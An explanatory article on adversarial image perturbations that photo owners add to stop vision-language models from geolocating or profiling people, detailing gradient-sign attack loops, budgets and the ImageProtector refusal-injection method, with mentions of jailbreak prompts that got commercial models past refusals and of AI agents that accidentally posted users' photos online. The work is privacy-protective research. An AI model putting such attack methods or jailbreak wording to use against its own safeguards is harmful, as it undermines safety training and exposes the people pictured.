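# Protective image perturbations against vision-language models, and how invisible they are

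## What image owners want to prevent, and how a vision-language model reads a picture

A protective perturbation is a small, computed change that the owner of a photograph makes to its pixels before publishing it. It is meant to disrupt a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes an image and text and answers in text, while the photograph looks the same to people. Most of the methods date from 2025 and 2026, and most concern privacy.

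Suppose someone posts a holiday photo of two friends on a terrace, with a tiled church behind them. A stranger downloads it, gives it to a VLM, and asks where the photographer stood and who is in the picture. Removing the GPS coordinates from the file before posting it would not change the answer. OpenAI tells developers that its models do not process image metadata, and Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* says the same about Claude. Any answer about the location comes from what the photo shows, such as the tiles, the light, the plants and the lettering on the menu.

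### What an ordinary photo gives away

Vision-language models are often good at working out where a photo was taken. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a test on 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos, which the models had to locate without tools or reverse image search. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7% of the photos within 1 km of the right spot. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, had a median error of 385 km but still placed 16.7% within 1 km.

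Old Flickr pictures may have been in the models' training data, although Anthropic got a similar spread of results on images from after the models' knowledge cutoff. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), a test for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, avoided this problem by using 52 previously unpublished photos. Several models placed at least 10 of them (19%) within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. No model came close to finding the exact spot every time. So a stranger with one outdoor photo has roughly a one-in-five chance of locating it to within walking distance, and better odds of finding the right area.

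Tools and extra photos improve those odds. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model now due for shutdown, used web search and image zooming to locate pictures of people at private homes with a median error of 1.09 km. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) considers an adversary who combines individually weak clues from all of a user's public posts.

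Whether the model can name the two friends depends on how famous they are. In *Mandela-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on well-known images, Kimi K3 agreed with the correct name for 87.5% of 40 recognisable faces and with a wrong name for 10%. That result is weak evidence about two private people on a terrace, who are much harder to name. According to Anthropic, Claude refuses to name people in images at all, but nobody can enforce such a rule on a model that runs on the stranger's own computer. On commercial services, jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training, can also get around rules of this kind. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) put location questions to commercial models inside such prompts, and the response rate rose to 100%.

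A photo can reveal personal information without showing a name or an address. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) lists traits from earlier studies of innocuous-looking images, such as demographics, socioeconomic status and lifestyle. One such study, cited in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found that VLMs inferred private attributes with 76.4% accuracy from pictures with no person in them.

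Privacy International's February 2026 report *Nowhere to Hide?* names covert surveillance, profiling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) as the immediate risks. Wang and colleagues recall the case of a man who, in 2019, worked out by eye where a Japanese pop idol lived from her selfies and assaulted her there. A VLM lets people without the patience to study photos that closely do the same.

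### From the file to the answer

The terrace photo goes through four stages before the model answers, and the first is resizing. According to Anthropic, a picture of 3840 × 2160 pixels sent to a recent Claude model shrinks to 2576 × 1449, so each pixel the model receives combines a little over two of the original ones. OpenAI lets the sender choose how much the image shrinks. On GPT-6 Astra, the "low" setting shrinks the photo to fit inside a 512-pixel square, while the default keeps a photo of this size as it is. Resizing can therefore blend together pixels that the owner carefully adjusted one by one, to a degree that the stranger chooses.

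The vision encoder then turns the pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. Its encoder, a network called SigLIP, has about 417 million parameters. It divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes one vector for each of the 4,096 patches. The model then averages the vectors of neighbouring patches, which leaves 256.

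A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works with its own vectors, one for each word or piece of a word (a token). The projector converts the image vectors into token vectors, so the language model receives both the church and the typed question as rows of the same kind of vector. In LLaVA, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector is a single matrix $W$, which turns an image vector $z$ into a token vector $h = Wz$. Other models use a small neural network instead. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes that arrangement in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, where the projected vectors enter the language model's context like any other token embeddings. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) also uses an encoder, a projector and a language model.

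The language model then produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. If $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $R$ an answer made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_r$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps, as Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leave My Images Alone*, write it:

$$p(R \mid x, q) = \prod_{k=1}^{r} p(t_k \mid x, q, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

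The image appears in every factor, so changing it can affect every step. The first few tokens matter most because the later ones depend on them. For example, an answer that begins with "I'm sorry" is unlikely to name a village.

### Why a few colour steps are enough

A vision-language model calculates the probabilities of its answers from the pixels, using arithmetic that is nearly all smooth. Someone with the model's weights can therefore calculate whether slightly raising one colour value makes a given answer more or less likely. Changing a single value has a tiny effect, but an image has a great many values, and a designer can change them so that their effects add up.

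A rough calculation shows how much more a designed perturbation affects the encoder than random noise of the same size. One patch in Gemma 3 holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colours each, or 588 values, and the encoder begins by taking weighted sums of them. Assume for simplicity that all the weights have the same size and differ only in sign. If every colour value moves one step in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by 588 times the change from a single value. If every value moves one step at random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by √588, or about 24, times that amount. The designed change is therefore about 24 times as strong as the noise. The real factor will differ because later layers are not linear, but this is roughly why camera grain doesn't change a model's answer while a computed pattern of the same strength can.

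To keep the pattern faint, most methods cap it with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change made to any single colour value in the image. For an original image $x$ and a published image $x'$, the rule is

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

where $i$ runs over all the colour values and the limit $\epsilon$ is the budget. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, which explains why budgets appear as fractions. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by at most 8 steps, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

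Budgets differ between papers. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results at 6/255, while *Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) allows 16/255. A success rate at the larger budget is no evidence about the rate at the smaller one. The norm also doesn't limit how many values change, so all of the roughly 2.4 million values in an 896 × 896 image may change by the full budget. It treats a change of eight steps the same in a smooth blue sky as in gravel, although the change is easier to see in the sky.

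### What the owner controls, and against whom

In the threat model of Shao and colleagues (a statement of what each side knows and can do), the owner can change only the picture's pixels, not the VLM's parameters, its training or the stranger's question. The perturbation also can't change the text around the picture. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) describes a woman who shared a video and then found Meta's assistant offering to look into her family. Perturbing the video's frames would not change the text that Instagram and Facebook already hold.

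The owner is also at a disadvantage because they act only once, before release, while the stranger can later rephrase the question, ask follow-ups, crop the photo, or keep it until a better model comes out. The platform may also compress the file before the stranger gets it. The adversary in *VeilLens* (2026) gets the image only at the resolution and quality that the platform provides, and a useful perturbation has to survive that step too.

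Researchers disagree about which model the stranger will use, which determines how much access the owner has to it. With white-box access, the owner has the model's weights and gradients and can compute the perturbation on the same model it is meant to disrupt. With black-box access, the owner can at most send in images and read the answers. Shao and colleagues assume white-box access, arguing that someone who wants to analyse personal photos in bulk will choose open-weight models because commercial services limit the rate of requests and are more likely to notice suspicious volumes. Wang and colleagues instead assume an attacker with unrestricted access to models such as GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 series. *VeilLens* describes a low-effort amateur who uses off-the-shelf tools and could choose either kind of model.

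The geolocation figures partly support both sides. Kimi K3's share of photos located within 1 km is not far below Claude Mythos Preview's, so open-weight models are a real threat, but the stranger with the holiday photo may well just use a chatbot. Even under the white-box assumption, the owner must guess which of many open models will be used. Shao and colleagues reduce the guesswork by computing one perturbation against several models at once.

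For closed models, the owner has to compute the perturbation on an open substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the target. An effect on a model that the perturbation was not computed on is called transfer. Transfer is plausible because VLMs can share components. LLaVA, for example, took its vision encoder from CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions. A perturbation that disrupts a widely used encoder may also disrupt other models that contain that encoder or a similar one. However, the makers of the leading closed models do not publish their encoders.

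### Refusal, error, and useless training data

One possible aim of a perturbation is to make the model refuse whatever the stranger asks, with some version of "I can't help with that". Shao and colleagues chose refusals because the same sentence fits almost any question and VLMs already produce such sentences for safety reasons. But a refusal may prompt the stranger to try another model. It can also interfere with harmless uses, such as the tagging and recommendation functions on social platforms that Fan and colleagues want to keep working.

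Another aim is to make the model answer wrongly. Wang and colleagues want it to place the photo far from its true location. A confident wrong answer gives the stranger no reason to keep looking until a second model gives a different one.

The remaining aim is to hinder training, where the adversary is whoever collects pictures to build the next model. The owner wants an unlearnable example, a training sample altered so that a model trained on it learns little that is useful. Consent to training can have consequences that owners do not foresee. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had accidentally put ChatGPT users' images online in 53 cases. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reports that the images came from users who had agreed to training use. Unlearnable examples could only have made the pictures less worth collecting, and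 would not have prevented the leak itself.

### From fixed labels to free answers

Two of these aims are older than VLMs: making a model misread an image and making images useless as training data. Early work on the first aim involved classifiers, models that assign each image one label from a fixed list. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier choose the wrong label. Most people treated this as a security flaw.

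In *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017) used adversarial perturbations to protect image owners from systems that recognise people in social media photos. They noted that blurring is unpleasant to look at and hides less than one would expect. Because the recogniser could process images to remove the perturbation, and the user does not know which countermeasure to expect, they modelled the situation as a game. They derived a strategy for the user that guarantees an upper bound on the recognition rate whichever countermeasure the recogniser uses.

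Tools against face recognition followed. Fawkes (2020) altered a person's photos so that a recogniser trained on them would learn a false version of the face. LowKey (2021) altered the photos that a recogniser stores for comparison, so that a new picture of the same person would not match them.

In all of this work, the owner knew the question in advance because the system was built to answer only one, either which label fits the picture or which person it shows. A VLM can be given any question the stranger types. Bai and colleagues use the examples "How old is this woman?" and "Is there any building?" for the same picture, and a perturbation that spoils one answer may leave the other intact. Because a VLM responds in free text, the owner can also aim to make it refuse to answer, which was not possible with an ordinary classifier because it always returns some label from its list.

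Success is also harder to define for a vision-language model than for a classifier, where any change of label counts. Bai and colleagues apply the classifier standard in their "untargeted" measure, which counts any response that differs from the original. Their stricter "targeted" measure requires the model to give a preset reply, "Unknown". Under the untargeted measure, a perturbation that changed the model's answer from "Lisbon" to "a terrace in Lisbon" would count as a success, even though the stranger would still know where to go.

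## How a perturbation is found within a per-pixel limit

The owner of the terrace photo may want a refusal, a wrong location, or an answer with one detail missing. The computation has the same form in each case. The owner chooses a loss $L$, a number that falls as the model's response gets closer to the wanted one, and searches for the change $\delta$ to the photo $x$ that makes the loss as small as possible within the budget:

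$$\min_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The second condition keeps every colour value between 0 and 1, because an image file can't store values outside its fixed range. Colour values are rescaled here so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

The search needs a loss that changes smoothly with the pixels, but the outcome the owner wants often doesn't. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop models disclosing traits such as age and race, so ideally it would minimise how often answers mention them. But darkening a pixel slightly usually leaves the wording of an answer unchanged, so counting disclosures doesn't show which way to adjust the pixel. *PrivMark* instead minimises a smooth substitute computed from the model's internal vectors.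 *GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) likewise replaces the distance in kilometres between the model's guess and the true location with a similarity between image features. Shao and colleagues need no substitute, because the probability of a given refusal sentence is already a smooth function of the pixels. A low loss still doesn't guarantee the wanted answer, so the owner has to question the model and read its replies.

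### The signed-gradient loop

Nearly all methods that keep to a per-pixel limit solve this problem with a version of the same short loop, which requires the weights of either the target model or a surrogate.

1. **Gradient.** The owner's program runs the photo and a question through the model and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the same arithmetic (backpropagation) to get one number for each colour value: how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.
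2. **Sign.** The program keeps only the sign of each number, plus or minus.
3. **Step.** It moves every colour value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. **Clip.** It returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value, and starts again from the new image.

In one line, with $x^t$ for the image after $t$ rounds:

$$x^{t+1} = \text{Clip}\left\{ x^t - \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t)\right) \right\}$$

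Attacks on classifiers usually raise the loss for the correct label, so their formulas have a plus sign where this one has a minus. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses a single clipping expression to keep each value within both the budget and the valid range. For an original value $x$ and a proposed value $x'$ on the 0–255 scale, the clipped value is $\min\{255,\; x+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\epsilon,\; x'\}\}$.

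Suppose a red value in the church's tiles starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, and its gradient is positive, so lowering the value lowers the loss. The value goes to 118, 116, 114 and 112. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the permitted range is 112 to 128, so clipping returns it to 112. It stays there as long as the gradient is positive. If the gradient later turns negative because the rest of the picture has changed, the value moves back up to 114. A value that starts at 3 goes to 1 and then stops at 0, the lowest possible value, although the budget alone would let it go further.

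Using only the sign of the gradient suits an L-infinity limit. The limit doesn't restrict how many values change, so even a value with a tiny gradient is worth moving by the full amount allowed.

### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of the argument behind the earlier estimate for one patch of Gemma 3. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have an average size of $m$, changing each input by at most $\epsilon$ can move the score by up to $\epsilon m n$. For a fixed $\epsilon$ and $m$, this maximum grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

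An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for vision encoders, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. Let every weight have size 0.001, so that no single value matters much. At a budget of 8/255, the aligned change moves the score by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

For random changes of the same size, the average shift is zero and the standard deviation is

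$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.012$$

The aligned change is therefore about 388 times as strong as typical noise, compared with 24 times for the single patch, which has far fewer values to add up. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds that a model refuses. A shift of 4.7 would then raise the refusal rate from 50% to 99.1%, while the random change would typically move it by only 0.3 percentage points, up or down.

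For a truly linear model this calculation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25, or about 64 colour steps. That is far too large a change for a personal photo, but the digit images are tiny, and with so few pixels each one has to change more. They also found that training a small neural network on random noise hardly protected it against signed-gradient changes. Networks trained on noise still got 86% to 90% of the altered digits wrong, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% for one trained on signed-gradient examples.

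### What the linear picture leaves out

A real network's gradient changes as the pixels change. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their fast method as evidence that networks are close to linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested that assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. They used small image classifiers built from linear pieces and followed the straight line from an image to its signed-gradient version. The line crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average.

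Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also found that larger perturbations resembled the gradient at the original image less. Some effective perturbations even pointed partly against it. These numbers don't carry over to vision-language models, which are much larger and have a different architecture. The 4.7 above does little more than show how small effects accumulate, and it isn't a forecast for any real model.

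The linear example has one score, while a VLM computes a probability for every token of every answer to every possible question. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that even with a handful of classes, one change usually can't line up with the weights of all of them. An owner who wants one perturbed photo to work against fifty questions has to compromise among fifty gradients.

In practice, a direction computed once becomes outdated as the image changes, so it is recomputed after each short step. Kurakin and colleagues measured the benefit on Inception v3, an image classifier, with 50,000 photos. A single full-size step roughly halved the classifier's accuracy even at a budget of 2 colour steps, but larger budgets lowered it little further until about 32. Repeated small steps lowered accuracy more than a single step at every budget below 48.

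### Variants of the loop

The single full-size step is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and takes one gradient computation. The loop with small steps, starting from the unaltered photo, is the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also lists it as iterative FGSM or I-FGSM, the name that Liu and colleagues use. Kurakin and colleagues took steps of 1 and chose the number of rounds by a rule of thumb, which gives 10 rounds at a budget of 8, two more than a value needs to reach the edge of its range. Perturbations against VLMs take many more rounds. Liu and colleagues use 200, and Shao and colleagues found that refusals of a single known question levelled off only after about 1,000.

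The name projected gradient descent (PGD) causes the most confusion, because papers use it for different loops and a reader can't tell from the name in a results table which one was run. The version of Mądry and colleagues also takes signed steps and returns to the permitted range after each one, but it starts from random points within the budget. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) treats the random start as the only difference between PGD and the basic iterative method. Shao and colleagues use the name for a variant of their own loop that follows the actual gradient values instead of the signs. On LLaVA-1.5 at 8/255, this variant did about as well as the signed version (a refusal rate of 91% against 88% with general questions) but took longer.

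Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several small images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. If the same holds for VLMs, one photo has many unrelated protective patterns of about equal strength, and an owner gains little by running the search again. These runs don't rule out a rare, much better pattern.

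Momentum changes the step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) replaces the latest gradient with a running total $g$ of all the gradients so far, in which older ones gradually fade:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu \, g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \text{Clip}\left\{x^t - \alpha \, \text{sign}(g^{t+1})\right\}$$

The division puts gradients from different rounds on the same scale, so a single huge one can't dominate the total. Xing and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.95, so a gradient loses half its weight after about 14 rounds. Suppose the rescaled gradient for the red value that starts at 120 is +1 for three rounds and then −1, in arbitrary units. The total goes 1, 1.95, 2.85 and then 1.71. Because it is still positive, the value keeps falling to 112, whereas the plain loop would have raised it back to 116. This steadiness helps the search get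 past poor stopping points. The 2017 paper also argues that it makes the result less specific to the model used in the search, which matters for transfer.

A warm start begins the search from an initial pattern instead of from zero. Xing and colleagues first compute one pattern that works reasonably well on many images, then train a small network, the generator, to adapt it to each photo. The loop then refines the result for 100 rounds, with updates that shrink from about 2 colour steps to 0.2. When they started from zero with the same amount of computing, suppression and refusal rates were 4 to 8 percentage points lower.

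The generator seems to contribute little to that gain. Its outputs for different photos were nearly the same pattern, with an average cosine similarity of 0.952, where 1 means the same direction. Xing and colleagues now recommend starting from the shared pattern alone, although they haven't yet compared the two starting points with equal compute.

### From the computed values to a posted file

The search works with fractional colour values, but an ordinary image file stores only whole ones. Steps of exactly 1 avoid fractions if the search starts from whole values. Shao and colleagues got their best results with steps of 0.005 to 0.007 of the full colour range, or 1.3 to 1.8 colour values, and *PrivMark* also uses fractional steps. Neither published algorithm includes rounding, so the values are rounded when someone saves the file.

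Rounding probably does little harm at these budgets. It moves a value by at most half a colour step, which is a sixteenth of a budget of 8. In the linear example, rounding would take about 0.3 off the shift of 4.7 if every error worked against the owner. Errors in random directions would take off less than a thousandth. Rounding can't break a whole-number budget either, because a value between 112 and 128 rounds to a value in the same range. Rounding does more harm at smaller budgets, and a change of 0.4 steps disappears. A careful owner would round first and then test the saved file, using a format such as PNG that keeps the values exactly, because JPEG compression changes them further.

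The size of the photo is a bigger problem. Shao and colleagues resize their images to 224 × 224 pixels, while a 4000 × 3000 phone photo has 36 million colour values, about 240 times as many as the resized image. An owner who wants to post the full-size photo could enlarge the finished perturbation and add it to the photo, but Liu and colleagues report that enlarged perturbations lose much of their effect, and lose more as the photo gets bigger.

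One likely reason is that models shrink photos to different sizes. Gemma 3 reads 896 × 896 pixels, so each value of a 224 × 224 pattern would become a 4 × 4 block of pixels. Each of the encoder's patches would then cover only 3.5 of the original values in each direction, instead of the 14 assumed in the search.

Resizing is smooth arithmetic, so the owner can include it in the computation and get a gradient for every pixel of the full photo. The resulting perturbation then suits one size. Shao and colleagues note that an owner who targets a single model could work at that model's resolution. Liu and colleagues try to cover several scales at once by using a random crop of the whole image and random 224 × 224 patches from it in each round. But their standard test images measure 640 × 640, and the phone photo has about 29 times as many pixels.

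### What it costs to protect one photo

Shao and colleagues report the computing time of their method, ImageProtector, in GPU-minutes (minutes of work on one graphics processor). With LLaVA-1.5 as the target, protecting a photo takes 10.2 GPU-minutes if the owner knows the exact question in advance and 45.6 if the perturbation has to work for a range of questions. The variant that follows raw gradient values takes 16.2 and 61.2 GPU-minutes, respectively.

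Xing and colleagues report that *PrivMark* takes 12 to 15 seconds per photo on a model with about 7 billion parameters, using Nvidia L40S processors. That is roughly 40 to 230 times as fast as ImageProtector, but it leaves out the time needed to train the generator, which would matter to an owner with only a few photos. The methods also differ in their aims and in their per-pixel limits, which are 8/255 for ImageProtector and 26/255 for *PrivMark*.

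Much of the gap probably comes from the number of rounds. If ImageProtector needs about 1,000 rounds for a single known question, each round takes about 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 seconds for *PrivMark*. The remaining four- to fivefold difference may come from different hardware, or from ImageProtector scoring a whole refusal sentence in every round while *PrivMark* only compares internal vectors.

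For an album of 200 holiday photos, *PrivMark* would need 40 to 50 minutes. ImageProtector would need 34 GPU-hours with one known question per photo and 152 with general questions. Protecting against several models at once takes more computation, because every round needs a gradient from each model and the search needs more rounds to converge. Shao and colleagues allowed up to 2,500 rounds for two models and 4,500 for three or four, and ran that test on only ten images to save computing time.

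Running the search for more rounds on a single photo doesn't reliably increase protection. With similar or general questions, ImageProtector's refusal rates fell after about 1,500 rounds, probably because the perturbation had overfitted to the questions used in the search. On LLaVA-1.5, the refusal rate for *PrivMark* peaked at around 200 rounds and was lower at 500, where some answers had degenerated into text that no longer counted as a refusal.

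## Making the model refuse every question about an image

Shao and colleagues presented ImageProtector in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. It uses the signed-gradient loop to make a model decline every question about a photo. They call it a visual prompt injection. In an ordinary visual prompt injection, an attacker alters an image so that a model carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. With ImageProtector, the photo's owner alters the image, and the injected task is to refuse. The owner's program picks a refusal sentence in advance and adjusts the pixels until the model is likely to produce it, without hiding any text in the image.

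### Scoring a refusal

Shao and colleagues collected ten refusal sentences from GPT-4, and their program picks one at random for each photo. The ten hardly differ (two are identical), and most are versions of "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Any other sentence, refusal or not, would fit into the same formula.

Taking the negative logarithm of the sentence's probability turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which is the cross-entropy loss. For a refusal made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_r$ and a set $Q$ of questions, the loss is

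$$L(x+\delta) = -\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{k=1}^{r} \log p(t_k \mid x+\delta, q, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

To cover several models, the owner averages over them as well.

Suppose the refusal sentence has ten tokens. On the unaltered terrace photo, a model that is about to name the church might give the first token, "Sorry", a probability of 0.001 and each of the other nine a probability of 0.99. The loss is then 7.0, of which 6.9 comes from the first token, so the search can reduce the loss most by making "Sorry" more likely. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 1.05 and the full sentence would have a probability of 35%.

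Shao and colleagues first aim to maximise the average probability of refusal, then replace each probability with its logarithm because that is smoother to optimise. This also changes which perturbation scores best. If a model refuses two questions with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 0.5, the same as if it refused both with a probability of 0.5. The logarithmic loss is 2.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so a very high probability of refusal on one question can't make up for a very low one on another.

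### Standing in for the stranger's question

The formula needs questions, but the owner doesn't know what the stranger will ask, so the program uses stand-ins that Shao and colleagues call shadow questions. These come in three types, depending on how much the owner can guess.

An exact stand-in is the stranger's question word for word, such as "Where was this photo taken?" If the owner can guess only the topic, they write one example and a language model rephrases it into ten similar questions. In one case, a question about what pedestrians must not do according to a white sign became "What is prohibited for pedestrians on the white sign?" and nine others. If the owner has no idea what to expect, they use fifty general questions, which GPT-4 writes when prompted to imagine someone uploading an image to a VLM service and asking about it.

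In each round, the program draws a few of the stand-in questions at random and computes the gradient from them. On LLaVA-1.5 with general questions, the refusal rate was 82% with one question per round and about 86% with three or more. Enlarging the whole set from 20 questions to more than 40 raised the rate from 86% to 88%. With 100 test questions, differences that small could be due to chance.

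The general questions are rather bland. GPT-4's sample includes "What is the shape of the object in this image?" and "How many objects are in this image?", but nothing about who is in the picture or which town it shows. The method relies on refusals carrying over from these questions to the ones a stranger would ask.

### How often the models refused

Shao and colleagues tested six open-weight models at a budget of 8/255, with a separate perturbation for each photo and model. They drew 100 image-question pairs from each of four datasets. VQAv2 and GQA are standard sets of questions about images, TextVQA has questions that require reading text in the picture, and CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. CelebA has no questions, so they used GPT-4 to write ten about private matters, including "Where does this person live?" and "How much money does this person make?" They asked each model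 every question three times.

GPT-4 also judged whether an answer was a refusal. It saw only the answer, along with a definition that counted any reply containing words like "sorry", "I cannot help" or "unfortunately". These are the average refusal rates over the four datasets for questions about the image:

| Model | Exact | Similar | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89% | 93% | 93% |
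| Qwen-VL-Chat | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 100% | 89% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 98% | 92% | 82% |
| **All six** | **95%** | **91%** | **86%** |

The two newest models, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL, almost always refused a question that the image's owner had guessed exactly, but their refusal rates fell the most when the owner had only general stand-in questions. Both date from early 2025, and none of the six models tested has a language model with more than 8 billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current open-weight model such as Kimi K3 would refuse.

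The models refused questions about text in the picture least often. With general stand-ins, the average refusal rate on TextVQA was 80%, and Qwen2.5-VL refused only 74%. This is a problem for the terrace photo, because the lettering on the menu may be the best clue to the town.

InstructBLIP resisted the most with general stand-ins. Shao and colleagues suggest this is because its projector, the largest of the six at 186 million parameters, extracts more reliable image vectors from an altered picture. A comparison with MiniGPT-4 gives this some support. MiniGPT-4 has the same vision encoder but a projector of 23 million parameters, and it refused 93% of the time. But its language model is also different. Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL resisted nearly as well as InstructBLIP with projectors of 40 and 45 million parameters, so projector size can't be the whole explanation.

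The results for faces are also hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues report that every model refused most often on CelebA, and suggest that safety training had already made the models more likely to refuse questions about faces. Their figures don't support that ranking for Phi-4-multimodal or InstructBLIP. With general stand-ins, InstructBLIP refused questions about faces slightly less often than any others. A model may also refuse to guess a stranger's income from an unaltered photo. LLaVA-1.5 refused none of the VQAv2 questions about unaltered images, but Shao and colleagues give no such baseline for faces.

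Xing and colleagues do give a baseline in their own test of ImageProtector, which used direct questions about a person's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. The refusal rate rose from 2.8% to 76.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 9.0% to 96.6% on Qwen2.5-VL. On InternVL3, a model outside the original six, it rose only from 53.7% to 64.0%. Their paper's default budget is 26/255, and they don't give a separate budget for ImageProtector.

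Those rates come from matching typical refusal phrases. When Xing and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the answers, with instructions not to count gibberish as a refusal, the rates under ImageProtector were 7 to 11 points lower. This left almost no gain on InternVL3, where the refusal rate was 56.6% with ImageProtector and 55.7% with unaltered images. So other researchers got the method to work on two models, but it does not work on every open model, and matching phrases like "sorry" may overstate its success.

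A larger budget doesn't help either. On LLaVA-1.5, refusals peaked at a budget of 8/255 and declined as Shao and colleagues raised it further. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a perfect search would do at least as well on the stand-in questions with the larger budget. Shao and colleagues attribute the decline to the same overfitting that sets in after too many rounds.

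### Why an attack without questions fails

Shao and colleagues compared ImageProtector with two earlier attacks, which they adapted to produce refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had designed one to get harmful answers out of safety-trained models, and Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used the other to inject instructions through images. When LLaVA-1.5 was asked general questions about VQAv2 images, Qi's attack produced refusals 2% of the time, Bagdasaryan's 51%, and ImageProtector 88%.

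The attack by Qi and colleagues computes its perturbation by searching for pixels that lead to a refusal when the image is the only input. In real use, the stranger's question comes between the image and the answer, and the model's next token depends on both. Since the search never included a question, it did not favour pixels that still cause a refusal when a question follows the image.

LLaVA-1.5 refused only one question in fifty, but the perturbation still cut its accuracy from 92% to 48%. This shows that a perturbation can make a model misread an image without making it refuse.

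Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack does use the questions, but it works on one token of the target at a time. A ten-token refusal takes ten steps, whereas ImageProtector scores the whole sentence in one step. Shao and colleagues' only explanation for the lower rate is that the attack had a different purpose. One possible reason is that a step that helps a later token can undo some progress on an earlier one.

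These two methods were equally good at keeping the stranger from a correct answer, as LLaVA-1.5 answered 3% of the general-question tests correctly under either one. Nearly half of the replies were wrong answers instead of refusals with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, compared with about 9% with ImageProtector. The refusal rate therefore understates how often the methods keep the stranger from a correct answer, at least on the model the owner targeted.

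### Asking again, or asking another model

A stranger who gets a refusal can ask again. Shao and colleagues tested this by showing LLaVA-1.5 the protected image once and repeating the question over several rounds, with the earlier exchanges kept in the conversation. The refusal rate dropped by less than 5% with exact or similar stand-in questions, but fell from 88% to about 70% with general ones.

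The owner needs the model to refuse in every round, and the share of photos that achieve this can't be higher than the refusal rate in the worst round. So in at least about 30% of these conversations, the model eventually gave some kind of answer. Shao and colleagues don't report how many of those answers were correct. The stranger in their test also never rewords the question or asks about a smaller detail, as a real one probably would. They suggest including whole conversations in the search, but haven't tried it.

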